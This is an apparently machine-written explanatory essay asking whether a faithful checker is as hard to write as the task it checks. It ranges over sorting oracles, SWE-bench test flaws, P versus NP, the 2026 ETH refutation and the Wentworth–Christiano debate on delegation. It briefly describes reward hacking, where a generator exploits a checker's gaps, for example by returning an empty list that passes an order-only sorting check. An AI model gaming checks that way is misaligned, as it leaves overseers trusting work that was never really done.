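# Whether writing a faithful checker is as hard as solving the task it checks

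## What a checker is, and the three costs of having one

Many researchers in computing and artificial intelligence (AI) hold that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so people can rely on an error-prone source of answers if they pair it with a good check. Critics reply that somebody has to write the check first, and that a check which is right about every answer already contains most of the knowledge needed to produce an answer.

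The optimistic view comes from computing, where it underlies the conjecture that P differs from NP. AI researchers now apply it to language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can write prose, computer code and proofs. John D. Cook, in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), argued that users can tolerate unreliable AI solutions wherever verifying one is far easier than generating it. Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* treats the same idea as a principle for overseeing work that people cannot fully check. For example, someone who would never find a bug in a large program may still be able to confirm one that a second model points out. The Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, argued in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that this relation is reversing for AI systems that write software, because they now produce complicated solutions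 easily and reliable checks have become the harder part. The title of Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) sums up a complaint programmers have about writing down what a program should do.

### Generators, candidates and checkers

A generator is anything that proposes answers, such as a person, a program or a language model. A candidate is one proposed answer, such as a completed sudoku grid, a program, a proof or a bridge design. A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects candidates. A teacher marking homework against an answer key is a checker, and so is a program that runs another program and compares its output with a table of expected results.

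The checker ought to track intent, meaning what the person who set the task wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that intent has no authoritative written form. Any text that records it is an approximation and may leave out something so obvious that nobody thought to mention it.

A specification is a description of what a correct result must satisfy, without instructions for producing it. For example, "a carton that holds twelve eggs and survives a fall of one metre" specifies a carton without showing where to cut and fold the material. Programmers sometimes write specifications in a formal language, a notation exact enough for a machine to process, and then use a proof tool to establish that a program meets them on every possible input.

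Most programmers instead test a program by running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. The test oracle is whatever is used to decide whether an output is right. William Howden's 1981 survey, quoted by DevelopSense, counted tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and even informal descriptions as oracles. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, points out that when no automatic oracle exists, a person has to look at the program's behaviour and decide whether it is right.

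A simulator is a program that predicts what would happen if someone carried out a candidate. A simulator that computes how far a bridge design bends under load becomes a checker once an engineer adds a limit on the bending.

### Faithfulness, and the case of sorting

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a candidate that fails the intent (a false acceptance) or reject one that meets it (a false rejection). Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls the first a miss and the second a false alarm. Logicians use "sound" and "complete" for checkers that avoid these mistakes, but they disagree on which word goes with which mistake. In *VerusEval* (2026), a sound specification accepts only correct results. In TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, notes on checking the output of automatic theorem provers, a sound verifier finds only real faults, so it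 never rejects good work.

A faithful checker accepts the correct candidates it will meet and rejects the incorrect ones. Faithfulness therefore depends on what produces the candidates. A checker that catches accidental errors may fail against a generator that has learned to exploit its gaps, a behavior AI researchers call reward hacking.

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3, and the checker tests only whether the output is in ascending order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program can pass this check without sorting anything by always returning an empty list, which has no items out of order. A program that always returned 5, 6, 7 would pass too. The checker accepts every correct answer, but it is only a partial checker, one that tests some of the necessary conditions of success and omits others.

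A second condition requires the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The checker now rejects an empty list unless the input was empty, and rejects 5, 6, 7 unless the input contained exactly those numbers. For a list of numbers, the two conditions leave exactly one acceptable output, so the checker is faithful. Neither condition specifies any step of a sorting method, such as comparing neighbours or swapping items. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language with a language model inside the tool that turns specifications into working code, and uses sorting as an example of a specification shorter than the code it replaces.

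Missing conditions also occur outside textbooks. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications, many of them translated from one formal language to another. They inspected a random sample of the translations by hand and found a few that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost a condition in translation, and in others the original human-written specification had failed to capture the plain-language description. A proof tool can't catch these errors because it checks a program only against the specification.

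A checker that is too strict is just as easy to write. In Brown University's programming assignment *Sortacle*, students write a test oracle for programs that sort people by age. If two people are thirty, either may come first, and a test that lists a single expected output will reject a correct program that puts them in the other order. The assignment therefore has students check the relation between input and output instead of comparing the output with a stored answer.

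### Running, writing and trusting

"Verification is easier than generation" can refer to the cost of running a checker on one candidate, writing the checker, or getting reason to trust it.

When people talk about the cost of a checker, most mean the cost of running it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as a standard example, because a grid takes a long time to fill in and almost none to check. He also gives examples where checking is no easier than solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to evaluate.

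A checker for a sorting program can confirm in a single pass that the output is in ascending order. It must also confirm that the output holds the same items as the input, which is essentially as difficult as sorting, according to *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*. The generator can make this second check easier by supplying a certificate, which is extra evidence that accompanies the candidate. In this case, the sorting program also reports where in the input each output item came from. The checker then confirms that each item matches the one at the reported position and that no position occurs twice, in time proportional to the length of the list.

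The sorting checker takes only two short clauses to write, but checkers for most tasks take more. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a tool that automates writing checkers for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks through software), because writing them by hand is slow and expensive. In one of their examples, an agent is asked to refund a customer. Company policy also requires a confirmation before the refund and a report after it, but neither is mentioned in the task, so the checker's writer has to know the policy or look it up. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) likewise observed that, in mathematical software, writing a checker for most problems takes considerable domain knowledge and some ingenuity, and that the writer can easily get it wrong.

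That possibility of error creates the cost of trust. Brown's students have to test their oracle by running it on programs, some that sort correctly and several that do not. Checking the tests for professional software can take a lot of work. Researchers use SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, to grade AI systems by running tests. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1 percent for tests that could reject valid solutions, and that the review discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks in the reviewed selection still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

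A small checker is easier to trust. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives a fourteen-line checker for certified sorting, which is short enough to prove correct formally. Once that proof exists, nobody needs to trust the sorting program. The same checker also works for any sorting program that supplies the certificate, whatever method it uses.

Writing a checker and gaining trust in it are one-time costs, while the cost of running it recurs with each check. If writing costs W, gaining trust costs T and each run costs r, then checking n candidates costs W + T + nr, and the average cost per candidate falls towards r as n grows. Wei calls this front-loading. Once there is an answer key, or a set of tests that covers enough cases, anyone can check each later solution in seconds. This is a real saving in AI training, where a model may attempt the same problem many times.

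A checker helps less when somebody wants one good solution to one problem. A sorting checker stays useful for as long as people sort lists, but the tests for a particular software fault are useful only for checking attempts to repair that fault. Whoever wants the repair must spend W + T before accepting a single one, and it makes sense to compare that with the effort of making the repair by hand. An answer key has the further drawback that somebody had to solve the problem, or already know the solution, to write it.

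### One candidate, or every candidate

A person reviewing one candidate can judge it directly, ask for an explanation, and send back anything they cannot follow, but a checker written in advance has to handle cases its writer has not seen. Krentsel and colleagues observe that people can often judge a concrete piece of behaviour more readily than they can state the general rule it falls under. In their example, a manager does not realise that refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid out the first four-figure one.

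Measurements of language models differ in the same way. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematical problems, and the share of steps they graded correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. That is evidence for the optimists, but the comparison is easy to pass, because a model that approved every step would already match the share it had got right. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead had 19 models write checkers in advance for 222 agent tasks, then ran the checkers on hidden candidates. The models scored between 10.6 and 62.1 on a scale where a checker that always returns the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Their checkers rejected 79.2 to 96.3 percent of the wrong candidates but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 percent of the right ones.

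Yin and colleagues argue that writing a checker is demanding because it must accept every valid solution, while a solver needs to find only one. In one banking task, a model wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the task allowed, so the checker rejected all nine correct candidates. Such a low score shows that skill at judging single answers doesn't always carry over to writing a general rule, but it doesn't prove that the checker was harder to write than the task was to solve.

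How much a checker must do also depends on what counts as one candidate. If the candidate is a sorted list, the checker examines only that list. If it is a sorting program, a faithful checker can accept it only if it sorts every possible list correctly. An oracle like the one Brown assigns tests the program on random lists, so it can miss a fault on one run and catch it on the next. A proof covers every list but can take far more work. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* cites a 1,000-line compiler component whose proof took 10,000 lines and more than a year of an expert's time. Certificates avoid most of that work because the checker examines only the runs that happen.

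Some general rules are still very easy to write because the problem statement contains everything they need. In a sudoku, each row, column and box must contain each of the digits 1 to 9 exactly once, and the printed digits must stay where they are. Someone who has never finished a sudoku can write a checker for these rules, and it will work for every sudoku.

Other tasks have criteria that someone must gather from the world, such as the refund policy or the effects of the diet. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a comparison of language models as solvers and as checkers, classes sudoku as quick to check. It concludes that checking an answer about specialised science or general world knowledge takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one. Tom Cunningham, in *LLM verification* (2025), similarly says that checking takes little effort when the truth depends on human judgment and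 a lot when it depends on facts about the world.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

The critics' position has a weak and a strong version. The weak thesis is that some checkers are as hard to write as the task is to solve. An answer key for a single sum establishes this, since whoever writes the key has to do the addition. The strong thesis is that faithful checkers are generally that hard to write. Sudoku and sorting are exceptions, and a defender has to argue that they are unusual. Both theses compare the effort of writing a checker with the effort of solving the task, so the speed of a finished checker does not settle either. The strong thesis also allows for partial checkers that are easy to write and still catch many errors.

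The comments on John Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) include an argument for the strong thesis that uses the example of buying a refrigerator. Nobody knows how to write down what makes one refrigerator best for a particular buyer's long-term values. If someone could write a function that scored any refrigerator correctly, the buyer could just score each one and take the highest, so all the difficulty is in writing the function. The argument works well for a shop with a few dozen models, and less well for sudoku, where the rule is simple and the number of possible grids is enormous. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI agents, offers practical support for the thesis, since it assumes that task authors did the work of solving the task in order to write the checker.

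Another commenter objected that anyone can tell whether a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. That is a partial check on a single bottle, and Wentworth's complaint is about the properties a buyer would not think to check. Wentworth claims that most household goods, when studied closely, have flaws the buyer never noticed, and that the makers have little reason to fix them.

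The dispute affects how far to trust a system that joins a generator to a checker. If faithful checkers are usually easy to write, an unreliable generator only means more attempts. If writing one usually takes as much work as solving the task, much of the labour saved on generation goes into specification, and the system is no more dependable than the knowledge that went into the checker.

Wentworth and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagree broadly about whether people can hand safety research over to AI systems, and Wentworth traces the disagreement to how easy verification is. He argues that people who neither understand what they want nor know what to look at will not get what they want by delegating. Several commenters rejected this account of Christiano's view, saying he had claimed only that checking is easier than generating, not that it is easy. Even a check that takes a tenth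 of the effort may be beyond the person who delegated the work. Someone who delegates to save time can, if necessary, solve one instance of the task and build a checker from the solution. Someone who delegates because they can't do the work doesn't have that option, and must rely on a faithful checker taking less knowledge to write than the answer does.

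## What complexity theory shows about finding and checking

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require as their size grows, has exact results on how finding an answer compares with checking one. Nearly all of these results concern the resources needed to run an existing checker.

### P, NP and 3-SAT

A standard example is the problem 3-SAT. The input is a formula whose variables can each be true or false. It consists of clauses, each of which joins three items with "or", and each item is a variable or its negation. The task is to choose values that make every clause true. This formula has three variables and four clauses:

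> (x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

Suppose a generator proposes setting x to true and y and z to false. The first and last clauses hold because x is true, the second because y is false, and the third because z is false. A checker can confirm this in one pass over the formula. It would reject an assignment with x and y true and z false, because that makes the second clause false.

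Finding a solution is easy here because there are only eight assignments to try. Each extra variable doubles the number, so a formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$. A computer that tried a billion assignments a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, but it could check any one of them in a single pass through the formula.

A problem is in the class P if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. *The Status of the P versus NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2009) gives the example of pairing up students who get along. There are more than 300 billion trillion ways to pair up forty students, yet an algorithm Jack Edmonds published in 1965 finds a suitable pairing quickly. Nobody knows a quick method for dividing students into compatible groups of three.

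A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that some program can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is an assignment that satisfies the formula. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P. 3-SAT and tens of thousands of other problems are NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP.

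*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes a problem in which a Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can check a proposed group in an instant by looking up its 44,850 pairs.

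Every problem in NP therefore has a quick checker by definition. P versus NP compares the time needed to run the best possible solver with the time needed to run a checker that is assumed to exist. Anyone who cites P ≠ NP as evidence that checking is generally easier than solving is relying on a sample of problems chosen because they are quick to check.

### Gaps that mathematicians have proved

Nobody has proved that 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time to solve. For some simpler tasks, though, there are proofs that finding a solution takes more computation than checking one.

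One is sorting by comparisons. A program that learns about a list only by comparing two items at a time has to tell every possible starting order apart from the others. Three items have six possible orders, and two yes-or-no comparisons have only four possible outcomes, so the program needs at least three comparisons. The same argument for a million items gives a minimum of $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000!)$, or about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a common method, uses fewer than 19 million. Confirming that a finished list is in order takes only 999,999, one for each pair of neighbours. (With a certificate, confirming that the items are the original ones takes no further comparisons.)

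The gap between finding and checking is far wider when the search has no structure to exploit. If at most one of N closed boxes contains a coin, someone looking for it may have to open all N, since it could be in the last box or in none, but someone who has been told where it is only has to open one. Even a quantum computer needs about $\sqrt{N}$ looks to find the coin, which is roughly how many Lov Grover's algorithm uses.

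This proof doesn't carry over to 3-SAT, because a solver can read the clauses and reason from them. If one clause can hold only when x is true, the solver can discard half the assignments without trying them. Proving P ≠ NP would require showing that no program, however it reasons from the clauses, can solve every 3-SAT instance in polynomial time.

In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick check for matrix multiplication that accepts a small risk of error. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To get the entry in a given row and column of the product AB, one multiplies that row of A by that column of B, item by item, and adds up the results. For two n-by-n matrices the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. Suppose the task is to multiply A by B, and a generator proposes C:

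$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The candidate is wrong, because the bottom right entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Freivalds' check doesn't compute that entry. It picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. These are the four possible choices of r:

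| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. Suppose C has an error in column j. Changing the jth number in r from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, changes the two sides of the comparison by different amounts, so they can be equal for at most one of the two settings. A wrong product therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds with fresh random choices. If each number in r is chosen from a million possibilities instead of two, the chance is at most one in a million in a single round, because at most one of the million values for the jth number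 makes the two sides equal.

Each round of the check takes about $3n^2$ multiplications. For decades researchers could not rule out a method of multiplying matrices that needed about as few. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts how OpenAI ruled this out in November 2026 for methods that use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Any such method needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions, and an algorithm OpenAI found a month earlier nearly matches that rate of growth. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, any such method needs at least 500 million of these operations, while a round of the check takes about 300 million and the schoolbook method takes a trillion. The lower bound doesn't cover programs that also manipulate the individual bits of the numbers.

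### Conjectured gaps since October 2026

Many researchers used to believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with n variables. Under ETH, a better algorithm might have a smaller constant in the exponent, but its running time would still grow exponentially.

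OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that its AI had found. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

where the O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation, and a research version of the company's Claude model found its core algorithm without human input. Both companies published proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

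The hypothesis is false because the exponent grows more slowly than n. The ratio of the exponent to n is the constant times $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks towards zero very slowly. If the constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for 65,536 variables would still be n. It would fall to n/2 only at $2^{256}$ variables, a 78-digit number.

The real constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version in the main text tries every assignment on all formulas with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables, and a version in an appendix does so on all formulas with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that reaches either limit.

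Majdoddin's *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines how large a formula must be before Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, improvements to the method lowered this threshold from about $2^{33858}$ clauses to about $2^{420}$. Majdoddin also proved limits on how far methods of the same design can go. People who need to solve 3-SAT in practice use other programs, which can often handle formulas with a million variables. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the new algorithm will never beat these programs.

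The refutation narrows the conjectured gap between solving and checking but does not close it. Checking an assignment takes time proportional to the length of the formula. A polynomial-time solver would need an exponent of at most a constant multiple of log n, while the new exponent eventually exceeds $n^c$ for every c < 1. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes returning to a slightly weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out an exponent of $n^{0.999}$ but allows the new one. The paper shows that many results that relied on ETH survive with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

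The new method also applies to any idealised machine that guesses a certificate and checks it, all within t steps. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, shows that an ordinary program can find out in $2^{O(t\log\log t/\sqrt{\log t})}$ steps whether any guess would succeed. This is slightly better than trying every certificate the machine could write down in t steps. It often brings no practical gain, since t may be much larger than the natural size of the problem. For example, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities, already had an algorithm that takes roughly $2^n$ steps. Checking a tour takes more than n steps, so the refutation brings no improvement there, as Fortnow points out.

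Other conjectured gaps shrank in the same month. One involves finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n whole numbers. Checking a proposed triple takes two additions. Researchers had long conjectured that finding one takes essentially $n^2$ steps, but Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about $n^{1.9992}$. Finding a triple this way is still far more work than checking one, but nobody has proved that every method of finding one must be.

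In November 2026 Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s. It concerns two quantities computed from a square matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both add up one product for every way of picking one entry from each row and column. Half the products in the determinant carry a minus sign, while none in the permanent do. The signs make the determinant much easier to compute, because they allow a shortcut that avoids listing all the products.

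VP contains the polynomials, such as the determinant, that can be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains sums of such polynomials over all 0/1 settings of some extra variables, and the permanent is among the hardest of these. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ operations, where Ω again hides a constant factor. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Anthropic's bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but it stays far below the roughly $2^n$ operations that the best known method takes. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound would equal $n^3$ at $n = 2^{27}$ and $n^4$ at $n = 2^{64}$.

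The theorem is about how much work it takes to compute a polynomial, and it involves no candidate answers to accept or reject. An NP problem is to decide whether at least one assignment works, while VNP adds up contributions from all assignments, so its closest counterpart in ordinary computing is counting solutions. Ordinary programs can also do things, such as inspecting the digits of a number, that additions and multiplications alone may not be able to imitate efficiently. Fortnow concludes that the proof offers no technique for separating P from NP.

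P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The ETH refutation weakened the informal evidence for P ≠ NP, because some of that evidence also supported ETH. Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, observed that algorithms and proofs of difficulty, found independently, keep stopping just short of the point where together they would imply P = NP. In the set cover problem, for example, one has to choose as few sets as possible that together include all n items. An efficient algorithm gets within a factor of ln n of the best choice, and any efficient algorithm that did noticeably better would prove P = NP. Aaronson took similar near misses as a strong sign that 3-SAT requires exponential time, which turned out to be wrong.

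P ≠ NP is a much weaker claim than ETH, so one can still believe it. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation and rose to 96 after the result about VNP. Fortnow also believes P ≠ NP, but does not expect to see a proof by a person or a machine in his lifetime.

### Claims with no short certificate

Adding four more clauses to the formula from the start of this section makes it impossible to satisfy:

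> (x or y or not z) and (x or not y or z) and (not x or y or z) and (not x or not y or not z)

Suppose a formula has three Boolean variables and eight clauses, and each clause rules out a different one of the eight possible assignments. The formula then has no solution. A generator that reports "no solution" has no assignment to give as evidence. It could supply a table listing a violated clause for each assignment, but with $n$ variables the table would have $2^n$ rows.

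The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is "Is this formula impossible to satisfy?", because a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. A "yes" answer may need a very long proof. Fortnow describes the same situation for formulas that are true under every assignment. He explains that showing some of these formulas have no short certificates of any kind would also prove P ≠ NP.

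Researchers have proved that some statements have only long certificates in particular proof systems. In 1985 Armin Haken showed this for resolution, a method that combines clauses step by step. His example was the statement that n + 1 pigeons can't each have one of n holes to themselves, which people see at once by counting. A statement with no short proof in one system can therefore still have a short proof if the checker accepts other kinds of reasoning.

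In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a very long proof while studying how far one can colour the whole numbers red or blue without giving all three members of any Pythagorean triple the same colour. (In a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest.) The question translates directly into 3-SAT. Each number gets a variable that is true when the number is red, and each triple gives one clause that forbids three blues and one that forbids three reds.

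The numbers up to 7,824 have a valid colouring. Recording it takes one bit per number, less than a kilobyte in total, and a short program can check it against the list of triples. The numbers up to 7,825 have no valid colouring, and the computer-generated proof of this took up about 200 terabytes, some 200 billion times as much space as the colouring. A shorter proof may exist, but nobody has found one.

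Claims that something is the best have the same difficulty. Adding up the distances is enough to check that a delivery route is shorter than 100 kilometres, but checking that it is the shortest possible route also requires confirming that no shorter one exists.

Checking a program can be even harder, because the claim covers every possible input. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no program can correctly decide, for every program it receives, whether that program sorts every list correctly. His proof covers any property of what programs output for their inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

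Sorting shows how the proof works. Given any program M, one can build a new program that runs M and then sorts its own input. The new program sorts every list if M stops, and otherwise sorts nothing. A checker that could determine whether any given program sorts correctly could therefore also determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and judges every program correctly, but it still allows a proof that a particular program sorts. A checker that accepts only programs with a formal proof can avoid all false acceptances, but it also rejects correct programs without one.

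### Asking the generator questions

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed in the late 1980s to check individual answers instead of whole programs. Their checker receives a program, an input and the program's answer for that input, and it may run the program on other inputs of its choosing. It must almost always accept if the program is correct on every input, and almost always reject if the answer is wrong. Either verdict is allowed if the program is right on this input but wrong on others. To prevent the checker from just solving the problem itself, Blum and Kannan also required it to run faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time the program being checked takes to answer.

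One example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots turns one into the other. Showing such a relabelling proves that two graphs are isomorphic, but nobody had an equally simple way to prove that they are not. Suppose a program reports that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, relabels its dots at random, and runs the program to test whether the relabelled graph is isomorphic to G.

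If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program answers yes exactly when the coin chose G. If they are isomorphic, scrambled copies of G and H look exactly alike, so the program can match the coin only by luck. Its chance of matching is one in two in each round, and less than one in a million for all twenty rounds. The checker can catch the error without being able to tell non-isomorphic graphs apart, because it only needs to relabel the graphs and record its coin tosses.

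This works despite Rice's theorem because each run of the checker verifies only one answer. Freivalds' check fits the same definition without calling the program again.

Interactive proofs take the idea further by letting the generator be any source of answers, even one that has unlimited computing power and intends to deceive. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a way to check how many solutions a formula has. It starts by turning the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For example, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which equals 1 if at least one variable is 1 and 0 if neither is. Three of the four possible assignments satisfy "x or y", so adding up x + y − xy over all four gives 3.

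A checker can confirm that total without adding up the four values:

1. The generator adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 while leaving x open, and sends the resulting expression, x + 1. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5, for which x + 1 gives 6. The generator must now send the original expression with x = 5 and y open, which is 5 − 4y. The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 5 and 1, and confirms that they add up to 6.
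3. The checker picks a random number for y, say 7. The expression 5 − 4y gives −23. The checker works out x + y − xy for itself with x = 5 and y = 7, also gets −23, and accepts.

To claim a total of 4, the generator would have to send a false expression in step 1, since the true one adds up to 3. It might send 2x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false and true expressions almost always differ at a random x. At x = 5 the false expression gives 11 instead of 6. The generator then has to send another false expression to support the 11, with the same risk of a mismatch. In the last step the checker checks the remaining value against the original formula, which the generator can't change.

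With n variables, the method takes n rounds, although the full sum has $2^n$ terms. For longer formulas, the lines become curves, and the checker keeps the numbers small by working with remainders after division by a large prime. A formula with no solutions has a total of zero, so the method can also check claims that no solution exists, which may lack short certificates.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to statements that alternate between "for every" and "there is", such as the claim that one player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. This proved that IP = PSPACE. IP contains the problems for which a generator can convince a polynomial-time checker of every true "yes" answer through such an exchange, with only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. PSPACE, which includes all of NP and co-NP, contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial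 amount of memory, however long it takes.

Fortnow describes a variant without conversation, in which the generator writes a proof in a special code and the checker reads only three randomly chosen bits of it. Every problem in NP has proofs of this kind. Reading three bits leaves a substantial chance of missing an error, but repeating the test reduces it.

Reducing the checker's work can greatly increase the generator's. Using the counting method to show that the numbers up to 7,825 have no valid colouring would involve a sum with $2^{7825}$ terms, which no computer could add up one by one. The 200-terabyte proof was possible because the solver found ways to rule out huge numbers of colourings at once. IP = PSPACE shows that a weak checker can confirm answers to very hard questions, but it assumes a generator strong enough to answer them.

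### The cost of writing the checker

Complexity theory treats the checker as a fixed program and counts the steps it takes, not the work of writing it. The same short program can check assignments for every 3-SAT formula, so its length doesn't affect how the running time grows. A problem is in NP if a suitable checker exists, even if nobody knows which program it is.

By running time alone, an answer key can therefore look just as good as a sudoku checker built from a few rules.

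People still have to do some of the work of getting the checker right when a computer checks a proof. For example, Szeider examined whether the statement OpenAI had proved in Lean expressed the refutation of ETH, and found that it did, with a slightly weaker running time.

In the Facebook problem, the friend lists and the number 300 come with the question, and the checker can be written directly from them. Suppose the boss actually wanted 300 people who would enjoy a weekend together. Someone would have to work out whether being friends on Facebook is a good sign of that, and what else matters. The time this takes isn't part of what P versus NP compares.

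## Whether checking is easier outside problems chosen for easy checking

Before the 2024 discussion of refrigerators and water bottles, John Wentworth argued that people who believe checking a solution is generally easier than finding one often get the idea from P versus NP. He objected that NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so P versus NP supports just the narrower claim that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy.

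He then gave an example in which finding a solution is easier than checking one. The task is to write a program that halts, or eventually stops. Any programmer can do this with one line that prints a word. Checking solutions requires deciding, for any given program, whether it halts, which Turing proved impossible.

Paul Christiano and others replied. Some questioned whether the belief comes from NP, and others whether the halting example compares the right two tasks.

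### Everyday checking

Christiano thinks most people believe checking is easier than doing because of ordinary experience. A reviewer spends less time on a paper than its authors did, investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He considers these cases relevant to AI because they come up wherever people want to delegate work.

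Wentworth answered that the everyday cases are also a selected sample, because people mostly outsource work whose results they can judge, which makes checking look easier than it generally is. He added that reviewing is quick only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if the penalty for missing one were death. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write a paper either if making an error carried the same penalty. He also said that, where fraud is the concern, delegation needs only a meaningful chance of detection.

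The two have different kinds of checker in mind. Christiano's examples are partial checkers, which can deter cheating while taking little effort. If a fraud would gain someone $1,000 and the penalty is $10,000, a one-in-five chance of detection makes the fraud not worth attempting. This works only if the threat of the penalty influences the generator and someone can repair the damage afterwards. Where a single missed error could cause a disaster, the checker has to be nearly faithful.

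### Sending candidates back

Christiano replied to the halting example with one about sand. In his example, the task is to make a pile more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, but confirming that a 6.0000001-inch pile qualifies would take very precise instruments and an agreed definition of "tall". The customer doesn't have to confirm it and can ask for a taller pile instead.

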